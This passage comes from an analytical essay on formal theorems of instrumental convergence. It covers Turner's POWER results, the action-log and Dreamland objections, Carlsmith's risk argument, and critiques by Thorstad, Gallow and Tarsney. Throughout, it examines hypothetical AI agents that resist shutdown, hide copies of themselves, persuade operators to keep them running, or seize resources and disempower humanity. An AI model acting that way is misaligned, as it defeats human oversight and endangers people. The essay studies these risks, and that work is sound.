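He claimed that any deterministic, time-reversible environment meets his condition, unless two actions can have the same effect. In a time-reversible environment, each state could have come from only one previous state, so we can work out the previous state from the present one. If only one action leads from that state to the present one, we also know what the agent did. We can repeat this back to the start and recover the whole sequence of actions without a written record.

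Ofer's claim holds only if the present state determines the previous one, even for an observer who doesn't know which action the agent took. This is a stronger condition than every action being deterministic and reversible. You can undo any turn of a Rubik's Cube, for example, but turning the front face and then the back face gives the same arrangement as turning them in the opposite order, so you can't tell from the finished arrangement which turn came first.

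The exception for actions with the same effect matters most after shutdown. If two actions always had the same effect, we could treat them as one, and the tree would still branch evenly. But an agent may have buttons that work while it is on and do nothing once it is off. If no log records the presses, every action after shutdown has the same effect, so the off side of the graph stops branching, as in the plain switch-off example. Ofer and Turner disagreed about whether anything in our world records an agent's choices after shutdown.

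### Why an idle log should not matter

Ofer assumed that instrumental convergence is real and used the log to test the formal account of it. A log that records the agent's actions and affects nothing else can be added to any environment, including one in which most goals that an agent might plausibly have favour gaining influence. All the actions then lead to equal POWER under independent rewards. If POWER measured the kind of power at issue in the instrumental convergence thesis, adding the log would eliminate instrumental convergence in that environment. Ofer thought this made no sense, because the agent can still do everything it could do before. He concluded that POWER with independent rewards is the wrong measure for environments of this kind.

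The trouble comes from giving every version of the log its own independent reward. In the switch-off example with k = 10, a goal can then place a high value on being off after one sequence of useless button presses and a low value on being off after another. If a goal ignores the log, all 1,024 versions of Off have the same reward, and the odds in favour of staying on return to 1,024 to 1. But a random draw almost never produces such a goal. Even if each version of Off could only have a reward of 0 or 1, with equal chances, the probability that all 1,024 would match is 1 in 2^1023.

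A sceptic could reply that goals about the log are as legitimate as any others, so a measure that covers all goals should include them. Ofer answered that the log is a tiny part of the environment, and adding it should not change what most objectives favour in any sense that matters for predicting AI systems. He suggested weighting each reward function by how likely people are to encounter an AI that pursues it, which would probably give simpler ones more weight. He also granted that POWER with independent rewards may match the ordinary idea of power well in many small problems, including many of the grid worlds that AI researchers use.

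Turner accepted the calculation, including the tie, but rejected the premise that a log cannot affect instrumental convergence. In his view, adding the log changes which goals the model can express, so it can also change what most of those goals favour. Ofer wanted "most goals" to mean most of the goals AI systems are likely to have, and we have little reason to expect a log that nobody reads to change those.

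## The reply: the agent's design fixes the states, and some worlds have no such tendency

Turner once shared the worry that his theorems depend on subjective choices about how to model the world, but by 2021 he had changed his mind. He argued that an agent's designers determine which states it has, so a critic can't add more at will. If they build an agent whose states record every action, he accepts that most of its possible goals favour no action in particular. He sees this as a correct result about an unusual kind of world.

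### Five googolplex ways to lose at Pac-Man

A trained agent takes in an observation and returns an action, and its designer chooses the form of each. In Pac-Man, the observation might be the current screen and the action a number that stands for a direction. Turner calls these choices the state encoding and the action encoding. The rules of the game determine how the screen changes after each move. If the next screen depends only on the current screen and the latest move, the two encodings and the rules together determine the MDP.

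He considers an extreme version of the worry. Perhaps the "game over" state is secretly five googolplex different states that happen to look alike. (A googolplex is 1 followed by 10^100 zeros.) In the switch-off example, suppose that shutdown comprises m different final states and that the agent can choose among them. With independent rewards, the probability that staying on is best becomes

2^k/(2^k + m).

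With k = 10, this fraction is 1024/1025 when m is 1. It falls to 1/2 when m is 1,024, as with the complete action log, and to about 0.1 per cent when m is a million. With five googolplex states, almost every goal would favour shutdown.

Turner accepts this arithmetic. He writes that if the extra states existed, optimal policies would tend to make the agent die immediately. We can check whether those states exist by looking at what the agent receives when the game ends. In his version of Pac-Man, it receives one screen showing the final layout, so the extra states don't exist. A reward function defined over screens also can't give different rewards to endings that produce the same screen.

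The formula applies only if the agent can choose among the m states. Suppose instead that shutdown leads at random to one of a million final states, and that rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Shutdown is then worth the average of a million rewards, which is very close to 1/2 for nearly every goal. Staying on is better unless all 1,024 of the other endings are worth less than that, which has a probability of roughly 1 in 2^1024. So describing shutdown in more detail makes more goals favour it only if the agent can choose among the added states.

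### Who chooses the encoding?

Adam Shimi, an AI safety researcher, agreed that the interface and the world together fix the MDP, but objected that the subjective choice has only moved to the interface. He imagined a Pac-Man model with only three states: the start, being caught by the red ghost, and living happily ever after. One move leads to the ghost and the other to the happy ending. If rewards are independent, each move is best for half of all goals, so avoiding the ghost has no advantage.

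Shimi did not think anyone should use this model. An agent that can't distinguish one safe position from another will play badly, so designers have a reason to include more states. They also have a reason to keep the model simple, which counts against including Ofer's unread blog. Shimi doubted there was one correct compromise, but he expected the reasonable ones to be similar enough that they would probably lead to the same conclusion about power-seeking.

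Turner answered that an agent's interface is an empirical matter. To predict whether the agents people build will seek power, we need to know how the world works, which agents people are likely to build, and which reward functions are likely to go with each design. He thought that none of these is a matter of taste, though we may be uncertain about all of them. He found it plausible that the choice of encoding would make little difference in practice, but he did not yet claim this.

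Shimi also worried that if checking the googolplex claim meant finding optimal policies and watching them act, the check could release an agent that tried to take over the world. Turner replied that nobody has to run anything, because the encodings and the dynamics are enough to work out the state graph.

He is right that critics can't invent states for an agent whose design we know, but he hasn't shown that every sensible design gives the same result. In the switch-off example, a company could build an agent whose input goes blank at shutdown, so that m is 1, or one whose input includes a continuing record of button presses, so that m is 1,024 when k is 10. Each model would describe its agent correctly, but most goals would favour staying on only in the first.

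### A world that amounts to filling slots

Turner applied the same reasoning to Ofer's sales chatbot. He agreed that if the text record continues after the customer leaves, POWER is the same whatever the chatbot writes. He saw no problem with this, because he didn't think most goals favoured any particular message in that world. Ofer disagreed, because he thought a sufficiently capable chatbot would still have reason to seize control of resources.

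Turner suspected that Ofer was mixing two models. In one, the world consists only of text and nobody can stop the chatbot from writing more. In the other, people can interfere with the agent or shut it down, which reduces what it can do afterwards. The state graph then no longer branches evenly, and Ofer's equality fails. Turner and colleagues had claimed only that certain symmetries are sufficient for a tendency to seek power, so an environment without them is not a counterexample.

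Ofer's world of atoms seems to avoid this difficulty. It is as complicated as Earth and full of people, yet the agent's strings of text appear in it at every step whatever those people do. Turner replied that it has the same structure as a much simpler world, a row of empty slots where the agent writes a string in the next slot at each step and nothing else happens. Every sequence of strings produces a different row, just as every sequence produces a different arrangement of atoms in Ofer's world. We can therefore match each arrangement with a row so that writing the same string in two matched states always leads to two matched states.

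Mathematicians call such a matching an isomorphism. POWER under independent rewards and the share of goals that favour each action depend only on the structure of the state graph, so both are the same in the two worlds.

Suppose the agent can choose from b strings at every step. With independent rewards, each string is the best first choice for 1/b of all goals. If b is a million, a string that starts a takeover of the world's computers is best for one goal in a million, and so is a string of gibberish. Anyone who believes that most goals in the world of atoms favour the takeover must also believe that most goals in the world of slots favour writing that string first. Turner called the second belief absurd and described his reasoning as "a knock-down argument".

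As in the bank example, people in Ofer's world can ruin a particular scheme but can't take away any of the agent's b strings. The agent can only steer towards one future or another. If the instrumental convergence thesis is a claim about most goals in this sense, Turner is right that it fails here.

The matching preserves the structure of the world, but not what makes a goal simple or natural to us. "Get the customer to pay as much as possible" is a short description of a goal about atoms. Translated into the world of slots, it becomes an enormous list of rewards for different rows of text, and nobody could see a pattern in it without knowing the matching. If we count all reward functions, this goal gets no more weight than any other assignment of the same numbers.

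Turner granted that the best policy for the sales goal might be very complicated. But he asked why most other goals would favour the same kind of behaviour, since a single example does not establish convergence. Ofer replied that he had not been talking about most reward functions. Such a count would be relevant if an AI's reward function were drawn uniformly from all the possible ones, but he did not think AI systems would get their goals that way. He preferred Bostrom's looser phrase, "a wide range of final goals", which doesn't specify a set to count.

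### What happens to the old goals?

Turner also considered how adding a log affects goals that people already had in mind. If we carry these goals over from the plain switch-off example to the version with a log, they don't depend on the log, so just as many of them favour staying on as before.

But goals of this kind are a very special class in the logged world. With k = 10, specifying one takes 1,025 numbers, one for each final state in the plain example, while specifying a general goal over the logged final states takes 2,048.

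The tie also depends on counting goals outside this class. One goal in this class gives 1 to every version of Off and 0 to every ending that follows staying on. Exchanging the rewards of one version of Off and one of the other endings produces a goal that favours being off unless the agent has pressed one particular useless sequence of buttons, so it no longer ignores the log. The orbit of the original goal contains more than 10^600 reward functions, but only two ignore the log. One is the original, and the other gives 0 to every version of Off and 1 to everything else.

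Turner thinks the log matters because it lets a goal reward the agent's actions directly. Given any sequence of actions, we can write a reward function that gives 1 to states whose log begins with that sequence and 0 to all others. This is harder when states leave out the history. He could think of one obvious state-based goal that doesn't favour survival, valuing being dead above everything else, but he struggled to name others.

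Turner challenged Ofer to write a reward function for Pac-Man, without an action log, whose optimal policy begins by circling the level anticlockwise. The discount factor had to be close to 1, so that long-run rewards would matter most. He said that such functions exist but seem harder to specify.

Ofer pointed out that a constant reward function doesn't favour survival in any environment, with or without a log. Turner agreed, but said his claim was about how many kinds of exception there are. In his view, a log adds so many that the tendency disappears for goals chosen without restriction.

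### The pixel-flipping world

Turner later compared three kinds of goal in a single environment. The agent looks at a square black-and-white image through a webcam for 50 time steps. At each step it chooses one pixel to flip between black and white. If it flips pixel 1 first, it "dies", and its later actions have no effect on what it sees. If it flips any other pixel first, it keeps full control until the end.

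He had realised by then that the proofs don't require an MDP. They apply whenever an agent chooses from a finite set of outcomes, or of gambles over outcomes, and maximises expected utility, where utility is a number representing how much the agent values an outcome. An outcome can therefore be a whole history, and the agent doesn't need to see the full state of its world.

Suppose first that the agent's goal assigns a value to each complete sequence of images. If the agent dies on its first move, only one sequence is possible. If it flips pixel 2 instead, it has 49 free choices left. With an image of 100 × 100 pixels, each choice has 10,000 options, which gives

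10,000^49 = 10^196

different sequences. By the bound from Turner and Tadepalli's theorem, at least 10^196/(10^196 + 1) of every orbit favours flipping pixel 2 over dying, apart from ties.

The tendency holds even if flipping pixel 1 doesn't kill the agent. Suppose it instead leaves the agent able to flip only two of the pixels from then on. The agent can still produce 2^49 sequences, or about 5.6 × 10^14. With independent values, the odds in favour of keeping full control are about 1.8 × 10^181 to 1. Turner gives 10^182, which is slightly too high because he rounded 2^49 down to 10^14.

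Next, suppose that the goal is a reward function over states, and that each state includes the image, the time step and whether the agent is alive. After the last step the agent stays in its final state forever, so its long-run average reward depends only on that state. Dying leads to one final state. For an image of 2 × 2 pixels, Turner counts 16 final states for a surviving agent, one for each possible image. This would make surviving better for at least 16/17 of every orbit.

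But the agent must flip exactly one pixel at every step, so only half of those images are possible at the end. The image starts with all four pixels off, and every flip changes the number of lit pixels by one, so the number is even after 50 flips. The agent can end with zero, two or four pixels lit, which gives 1 + 6 + 1 = 8 images. The correct share is 8/9. Turner's 16/17 would be right if the agent could also leave the image unchanged at some step.

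Finally, suppose the goal assigns value to the complete sequence of images and actions. A dead agent still chooses a pixel at each step. These choices don't affect what it sees, but they are part of the history, so the goal can assign a different value to each sequence of choices. In the 2 × 2 version there are now 4^49 histories after dying and 4^49 after flipping pixel 2. Since the two sets match one to one, the swapping argument works in both directions and neither move has an advantage.

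The results for the 2 × 2 image are:

| What the goal assigns value to | Outcomes after dying | Outcomes after flipping pixel 2 | Share of goals that favour pixel 2 over dying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences of images | 1 | 4^49, about 3.2 × 10^29 | all but about 1 in 3 × 10^29 |
| Final states | 1 | 8 | 8/9 |
| Sequences of images and actions | 4^49 | 4^49 | 1/2 |

The shares assume independent values, which rules out ties. Turner describes the tendency as strong for goals over sequences of images, moderate for goals over states and absent for goals over sequences of images and actions. In the last case, he expects optimal behaviour to look like random twitching.

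A more detailed description can therefore strengthen the tendency as well as weaken it. Moving from final states to sequences of images adds detail only for a surviving agent, because a dead agent has just one possible sequence. This makes survival better for more goals. Adding actions to the record then adds outcomes only for a dead agent, because consecutive images already show which pixel the agent flipped until it dies.

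Turner's labels also depend on the size of the image. With 100 × 100 pixels, an agent that begins by flipping pixel 2 can reach about 1.5 × 10^133 different final images. There are far more sequences, 10^196, mainly because the same 49 pixels can be flipped in about 6 × 10^62 orders that all give the same final image. Turner suggests that a random goal over sequences of observations may be far more dangerous than a random reward function over states. The difference is large in the small world, where one reward function in nine favours dying, but in the big world nearly every goal of either kind favours staying alive.

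He notes that a goal over images and actions can also count as a goal over images alone, if each image shows the agent's previous action. So whether the tendency exists depends on whether anything the agent sees still reflects its choices after it dies, and that depends on the agent's design and surroundings.

These counts also assume that the environment involves no chance. A commenter imagined that flipping pixel 1 also turns on an orange or purple light at random, while flipping pixel 2 turns on a red, green or blue one. Each plan that starts with pixel 1 then leads to a gamble over two histories, and each plan that starts with pixel 2 leads to a gamble over three, so swapping histories can't turn one kind of gamble into the other. Turner agreed that the theorems don't cover this case. He still expects no interesting tendency for goals over images and actions when chance is involved, but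 he has not proved it.

### Any behaviour is optimal for some goal

Turner's result for action histories resembles an earlier argument by Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher and one of Turner's co-authors on *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Shah was responding to coherence arguments. According to these, an agent whose choices are inconsistent will sometimes choose a strategy that can do worse than another but never better. A very capable agent should avoid such strategies, so it should look to us as if it maximises expected utility. Some people concluded that it would also pursue goals in the way Omohundro and Bostrom described.

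Shah replied that the description fits any behaviour at all. Take any policy π, and let h be the history so far and a the agent's next action. Define

U(h, a) = 1 if π would choose a after h, and 0 otherwise.

An agent that follows π gets 1 at every step, which is the most it can get. Shah's examples include a robot that twitches constantly and an agent that always chooses the action whose name starts with "A". Both maximise a utility function of this kind, yet neither has any reason to gather resources or resist shutdown. We therefore can't infer whether a system will seek power just from the fact that we can describe it as maximising utility.

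One commenter pointed out that the construction needs a small change if episodes can end. Suppose π accepts shutdown at once, and shutdown ends the episode. An agent that follows π gets a total utility of 1. An agent that stays on gets 0 for its first action, but it could then follow π for the next ten steps and get 10. To prevent this, the utility function must give 0 for every action after the agent first departs from π. Shah accepted the point and said he had been assuming that episodes never end, in which case both versions work.

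Shah's construction proves only that each behaviour is optimal for at least one goal. Turner makes a stronger claim about how many goals favour each choice. In the logged switch-off example with k = 10, each of the 2,048 complete sequences of actions is best for exactly 1/2,048 of goals with independent rewards.

Both results depend on goals that reward actions for their own sake. Another commenter observed that the twitching robot might want to avoid breaking down and to gain control of resources if it were trying to twitch as much as possible in the future. Shah agreed that a superintelligent agent with that goal would be a threat. But a robot whose motors follow a random number generator isn't trying to bring about future twitches. The two robots might move the same way for a while, but only the first would have a reason to prevent its own shutdown.

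Shah still thought it likely that people would build goal-directed systems. He also expected an agent with an explicitly written utility function to be goal-directed most of the time, because such a function would have to be fairly simple. But he argued that these are claims about what people will build, and that no theorem about coherence proves them. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, disputes this and argues that coherence arguments do give some reason to expect goal-directed behaviour, by which she means consistently making certain favoured outcomes more likely.

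### How much weight should the log get?

Turner and Ofer agree about the mathematics but differ over what "most goals" should mean. Turner argued that equally many goals favour each action in an evenly branching tree, so anyone who still sees convergence there has to explain in what sense it exists. Ofer answered by giving more weight to the goals that AI systems are likely to have.

Turner's definition of POWER allows this, because it works with any distribution over reward functions. We can see what is at stake by mixing two kinds of goal in the logged switch-off example. Suppose that a fraction p of goals ignore the log, with independent rewards for the original final states. The rest give an independent reward to every logged state. The probability that staying on is best is then

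p × 2^k/(2^k + 1) + (1 − p)/2.

With k = 10, this is 50 per cent when p is 0, about 75 per cent when p is 1/2 and about 95 per cent when p is 9/10. Turner's count of all goals over the logged states corresponds to p = 0. If p is instead meant to describe the AI systems we are likely to encounter, we cannot infer its value from the structure of the environment.

A goal can give the log some weight and still favour staying on. Suppose each original final state has an independent reward between 0 and 1, and the log adds an independent bonus between 0 and 0.01. A switched-off agent can choose the best of 1,024 bonuses, but its basic reward for being off is fixed. Staying on is best for about 99.6 per cent of these goals, compared with 99.9 per cent without the bonuses. The tie appears when useless button presses affect the reward as much as everything else does.

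Ofer expected a preference for simple goals to have much the same effect as excluding goals that depend on the log. Turner was less sure, because "reward any log that begins with these three actions" is also a simple goal. But he agreed that the goals people might want to give an AI usually have a lot of structure, and he still expected instrumental convergence in practice for such goals.

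## The sceptics: counting goals does not show that an agent will seize power

Turner and Ofer disagree about how to formalise instrumental convergence, but both expect it to hold for many of the goals AI systems are likely to have. Several philosophers accept that power is useful for many goals, but doubt that this gives us reason to expect an AI system to take control away from people.

### Carlsmith's six premises

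The claim about AI systems taking control is part of a longer argument. The best-known version of that argument is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021), a report the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith wrote for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. A draft of the report prompted Ofer's example of the unread blog. Carlsmith considers AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans based on models of the world. Those models are accurate enough to show what would follow from gaining power over people. He calls these APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware".

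His argument has six premises, and each assumes that the earlier ones are true:

1. By 2070, it will be possible and affordable to build APS systems.
2. People will have strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that sometimes would, but still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and cause great harm, for instance more than $1 trillion of damage in total.
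5. Some of this power-seeking will go so far that nearly all of humanity permanently loses power.
6. This loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith gave each premise a rough probability and reached an overall estimate of about 5 per cent. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10 per cent.

Instrumental convergence matters most for the fourth premise. Carlsmith hypothesises that strategic and intelligent agents will, by default, have reason to gain and keep power because it helps them pursue their objectives. If so, a system with the wrong objectives would have reason to resist correction, unlike radioactive material from a leaking nuclear plant, which doesn't resist being cleaned up. The third premise also relies partly on the hypothesis, because aligning a system is harder if power would help with nearly every useful goal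 we could give it.

Carlsmith tries not to rely on modelling agents as utility maximisers, so his argument doesn't depend on Turner's theorems. But the theorems would give his hypothesis precise support if they applied to the systems he has in mind.

### From useful to catastrophic

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks that they don't provide this support. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that are easy to run together:

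- **Goal Realization:** certain things, such as power, would raise an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue these things.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** they would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose power.

More money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he knew he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Most people want some money and influence, but very few want total control over humanity, and not only because they expect to fail. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that a state may seek power without wanting to destroy all its competitors, since it may give some weight to the welfare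 of people elsewhere. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, adds that arguments of Bostrom's kind need an account of what it means to promote a goal.

Thorstad is only partly right that Carlsmith's argument needs the third claim. Carlsmith's fourth premise concerns "some" deployed systems, while Catastrophic Goal Pursuit concerns a wide range of agents. If companies deploy many different systems, the fourth premise could be true even if most of them never seek power. But Carlsmith's argument does need some systems to seek power to an extreme degree, and showing that power is useful doesn't establish that any will.

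Defenders often fill the gap by arguing that AI systems will be misaligned, meaning they will have goals we don't want. Thorstad replies that most misalignment would be harmless. A system that cares slightly too much about whether people drink green tea is misaligned, but it has no reason to disempower anyone. The argument works only if systems give far too little weight to human disempowerment, or care about something else so much that it outweighs their concern about disempowering humans.

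Training has sometimes produced the wrong goal. One agent learned to open chests with keys, but collected keys and ignored the chests in places where keys were plentiful. Thorstad notes that this system was very simple. He asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research if its sole aim were to cure cancer quickly. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that a model can recognise the objection to such a plan, but an answer in conversation is weak evidence of what a system would do during a long task with real resources.

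### Avoiding shutdown and taking over

Turner and colleagues proved that most goals favour avoiding a terminal state such as shutdown. Thorstad objects that Carlsmith's argument requires a different conclusion. The theorems help explain why people couldn't simply switch off an agent that was already trying to take over, but not why it would try in the first place. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

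Thorstad considers two ways to defend the conjecture. The first is that an agent that wants to keep its options open will take all the resources it can, partly to stop people from using them against it. But people also like to keep their options open, and they rarely cause a disaster to do so. The second is that most goals favour moving to states with more POWER. But POWER measures how well an agent can achieve a range of goals. An agent that wants to save the whales will also try to put itself in a good position to save them. We can't tell whether that would harm people unless we know what the agent wants and what would satisfy it.

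An older theorem by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares deals with resources directly. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024), an earlier version of Thorstad's paper, describes their model. The universe consists of separate regions, and at each step an agent divides its resources among them. What it does in one region may produce more resources to use later. The agent maximises the sum of the utilities it assigns to the regions. If it doesn't care what happens in some region, it will prefer to drain that region's resources if it can gain more utility by using them elsewhere.

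If people live in the drained region, the theorem comes much closer to what defenders need. Thorstad answers that the argument then depends on how the agent weighs different things, which was already in dispute. A defender could reply that indifference is the natural default, because a goal about one part of the world leaves out most of the rest. That may be true of a goal such as calculating digits of π, but it is much less clear for a system whose training covers almost every topic people write about.

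The objection is correct about what Turner and colleagues proved, but shutdown and disempowerment are connected, because an agent that people may want to switch off can avoid shutdown only by limiting what they can do. Thorstad accepts that the shutdown result would support Catastrophic Goal Pursuit if an agent saw no way to stay on except to disempower humanity completely. In other situations, it might only need to hide a copy of itself or persuade its operators to leave it running.

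### Dreamland

Thorstad also argues that designers could remove the threat by changing the environment. Suppose they replace the single state Off with a large network of states called Dreamland. The agent can move between any two of its states in one step, but once it enters Dreamland it can never leave. Each state corresponds to a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in the left or right region of the three-region graph. By the swapping proof, most goals then favour entering Dreamland.

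Suppose the agent in the switch-off example can settle in any of a million Dreamland states. These count in the same way as the hidden versions of "game over" in Turner's googolplex case, so with k = 10, staying out of Dreamland is best for only about 0.1 per cent of goals with independent rewards. Turner could dismiss the hidden versions because they did not exist, but Dreamland's designers build its states, and the agent can tell them apart and choose among them.

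Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders with two unattractive options. They can accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then designers have a simple remedy, which is to build Dreamland and teach agents about it. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would realise that counting one sheep is much like counting another, and so would value all these states about equally. He has some sympathy for this answer. But then we can't predict much about what an agent will do by counting states, and the case for expecting it to avoid shutdown relied on doing so.

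A defender could accept the first option and deny that the remedy is simple. Dreamland attracts most goals only if it offers endings that the agent can't reach elsewhere. Suppose an agent outside Dreamland can run any of the same N internal processes alongside whatever else it does. Each of the 2^k endings outside then comes in N versions, and the probability that staying out is best becomes

2^k × N/(2^k × N + N) = 2^k/(2^k + 1).

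With k = 10 this is again 1024/1025, however large Dreamland is. Designers would have to prevent the agent from counting sheep anywhere else, which is hard to guarantee for a program that can run other programs. A real Dreamland would also depend on computers that somebody could turn off, so an agent that cared about Dreamland's states might want to secure those computers before going in.

These replies successfully defend the theorem, but they don't help anyone predict what an AI system will do. The share of goals that favour staying out goes from 0.1 to 99.9 per cent depending on where the agent can count sheep, and hardly any goal that a designer would choose involves counting sheep. Dreamland is therefore a poor safety measure, but it is a good reason not to treat the share of possible goals that favour an action as the probability that a real system will take it.

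### Agents with exchanged rewards

Thorstad also questions counting within orbits, asking why it should matter what an agent would do if its rewards were swapped between states. In his example, an agent in the three-region graph gives Off a reward of 3, both left-hand states 2, both right-hand states 1, and Start and the two entrances 0, so it favours shutting down. Swapping the rewards of Off and R2 produces a goal that favours going right, and swapping those of Off and L1 produces one that favours going left. These eight rewards can be arranged in 1,680 ways. For an agent that maximises its average reward, shutdown is the single best choice in only 321 of them, or about 19 per cent.

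But the agent acts on the rewards it has. Other ways of assigning those rewards to outcomes are relevant to the agent only if it could easily have ended up with one of them. Thorstad compares this with his own choice between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. His upbringing and his ability to learn from others both pushed him towards these values, so it is not just luck that he doesn't have them the other way round.

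He then adds the options of blackmailing the lady, at −150, and murdering her, at −500. The four values can be assigned to the four options in 24 ways, and helping gets the highest value in only six. Adding more crimes would reduce this share without making him any more likely to commit one. He argues that, similarly, the number of harmful things an AI system could do has little influence on whether its training will make it want to do them.

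One answer, from the forum commenter Elstner, is that the theorems describe what happens when we select agents from a whole collection, rather than how a particular agent behaves. He thinks later work on trained agents applies more directly to individual systems. On this reading, what the theorems imply depends on how agents are selected. Developers do not select at random, and Thorstad objects in his earlier paper that the theorems assume almost nothing about what designers do. He says they show at most that designers need to use some judgement.

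The comparison with a well-brought-up person also has a weakness. Thorstad expects a superintelligent agent to need far less than perfect moral learning to see that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity. But an agent may understand that something is wrong and still not care. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis allows for this, since it holds that almost any level of intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal. In the earlier paper, Thorstad accepts the distinction between understanding and caring, but thinks that defenders have to argue, not just assume, that advanced systems will lack moral motivation. He also finds it odd to imagine an agent clever enough to defeat humanity but too simple to weigh the reasons against doing so.

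### Gallow's randomly drawn desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow for the sake of argument grants defenders the assumption that Thorstad rejects, that an AI system's desires are random. He then asks how a perfectly rational agent with such desires would behave.

Gallow's model starts with a finite list of worlds, which are all the ways things might turn out as far as the agent knows. The agent's desires assign each world a value. Gallow calls desires randomly sampled if they meet three conditions: every world has the same expected value, values above and below that average are equally likely, and knowing one world's value doesn't help predict another's. The agent chooses the act with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the worlds the act might lead to, weighted by their probabilities.

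Gallow concentrates on "grand-world" decisions, in which two different acts can never lead to the same world. Each world therefore records at least what the agent chose, as an action log does, so the agent can care about how it gets something as well as what it gets. He considers this more realistic. If we want to know whether an agent that calculates digits of π will disempower humanity, we shouldn't assume in advance that it doesn't mind interrupting its calculations.

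For a single decision, he proves that any two acts are equally likely to be the better one. So no act has more than an even chance of being the single best choice, because it must beat every alternative and beats any one of them only half the time. He also proves that in a grand-world decision with n available acts, each has a probability of at least 1/2^(n−1) of being best, which is 25 per cent for three acts and 12.5 per cent for four.

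Gallow nevertheless finds three biases. The first is towards acts that leave less to chance, at least when values follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. This is because an uncertain act averages good worlds with bad ones, as with the sales chatbot's coin flips. Suppose the agent can choose one certain ending or either of two coin flips, each between two other endings. The certain ending is best about 37 per cent of the time, and each coin flip about 32 per cent.

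The second bias is towards keeping its present desires. Suppose the agent can either keep them and then choose between prizes a and b, or adopt new desires that will make it choose a. The three possible outcomes are keeping its desires and getting a, keeping them and getting b, and changing them and getting a. If their values come from the same distribution, changing is best only one time in three. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), whose co-authors include Helena Ward and Jen Semler, disputes the general principle that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals.

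The third bias is towards choices that lead to more choices. Suppose the agent sees a different prize each day and the game ends when it takes one. With 1,025 prizes, this is the switch-off example in another form, so waiting on the first day is best with probability 1024/1025. Gallow accepts this conclusion, which is consistent with his result that no single act has more than an even chance, because waiting is the first step of 1,024 different plans.

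The same reasoning limits what we can conclude about resources or technology from Gallow's pairwise result. If nearly all of an agent's plans begin with improving its technology, the agent will probably begin that way, even though any two complete plans are equally likely to be the better one. Gallow doesn't dispute this, but he denies that improving technology opens up more plans in every decision an agent might face.

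### How strong are these biases?

The bias towards more choices may conflict with the bias towards less uncertainty. In a reply to commenters, Gallow said that an early action may allow more plans but make their results less predictable, and that he had no idea which bias would be stronger in a particular case.

A variant of the switch-off example shows how much this could matter. Being off leads to one certain ending. Staying on allows 1,024 plans, but each plan now leads at random to one of several equally likely endings of its own. Each ending's value is drawn independently from the same bell curve.

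| Possible endings of each plan | Probability that staying on is best |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% |
| 10 | about 85% |
| 100 | about 63% |
| 10,000 | about 51% |

The agent has 1,024 plans in every row. But when each plan averages over thousands of unrelated endings, all the plans have nearly the same expected utility, and the one certain ending beats them almost half the time. A defender can reply that a superintelligent agent would be unusually good at predicting and controlling what happens, which would move the agent back towards the top of the table.

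Gallow also doubts that any of the three biases favours harming people. Trying to eliminate humans might leave more to chance than living alongside them, because the attempt could depend heavily on how they respond, even if a world without them might be more predictable. People also create choices for an agent, because it has to keep responding to them, though they might threaten its future choices. And they might help to satisfy its desires as well as try to change them.

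He warns that an agent that prefers to keep its options open does not necessarily prefer to survive. Suppose an agent can either stop and be safe or play a round of Russian roulette, with a one in six chance of dying. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. Playing allows more plans than stopping, so an agent with random desires is more likely to play. If the game lasts at most two rounds, and the value of each possible ending is drawn independently from the same bell curve, playing the first round is best about 64 per cent of the time.

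This shows that an agent may risk its existence to reach endings it couldn't otherwise reach. It doesn't contradict the shutdown theorems, which compare a terminal state with alternatives that the agent can reach for certain. Gallow adds that even a real bias may be small in absolute terms. People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but both answers are very unlikely. He concludes that the biases give at best weak support to Bostrom's view that existential catastrophe is the default outcome of creating superintelligence.

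### Tarsney's definitions of power

Gallow's numbers depend on the assumption that desires are independent. When critics objected to his way of distributing probabilities, he asked which distribution they would use instead. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, asks what we can say if we assume much less.

He represents an agent's situation as a decision tree with choices, chance events and final outcomes. Each plan the agent could follow assigns a probability to each outcome, and he calls this assignment a lottery. The lotteries available at a point in the tree describe everything the agent can still bring about, and an agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of them.

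Tarsney's "random agent" maximises expected utility. Its utility function comes from a distribution that treats all outcomes alike and rules out no region of possible goals in advance, though the chance of being indifferent to everything is zero. The values of different outcomes need not be independent. He then compares four definitions of a "wider range" by asking what a random agent would do if it had to choose between two positions:

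| A position gives more power if its lotteries ... | A random agent is ... |
|---|---|
| include all the other position's lotteries and some more | more likely to choose it |
| extend beyond the other's in every direction | almost certain to choose it |
| include a relabelled copy of the other's and some more | at least as likely to choose it |
| extend in every direction beyond a relabelled copy | more likely to choose it |

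A relabelled copy swaps some outcomes for others, as in the swapping proof. Extending "in every direction" means the agent can start from any of the other position's lotteries and shift a little probability from any outcome to any other. General-purpose resources such as money or computing power might come close to allowing this, because they help with many things.

The first definition covers survival. A dead agent has only one lottery available, because it cannot act. With some idealisation, a living agent can get the same lottery by choosing to do nothing, and it usually has others available too. Free information is similar, because an agent can always ignore it.

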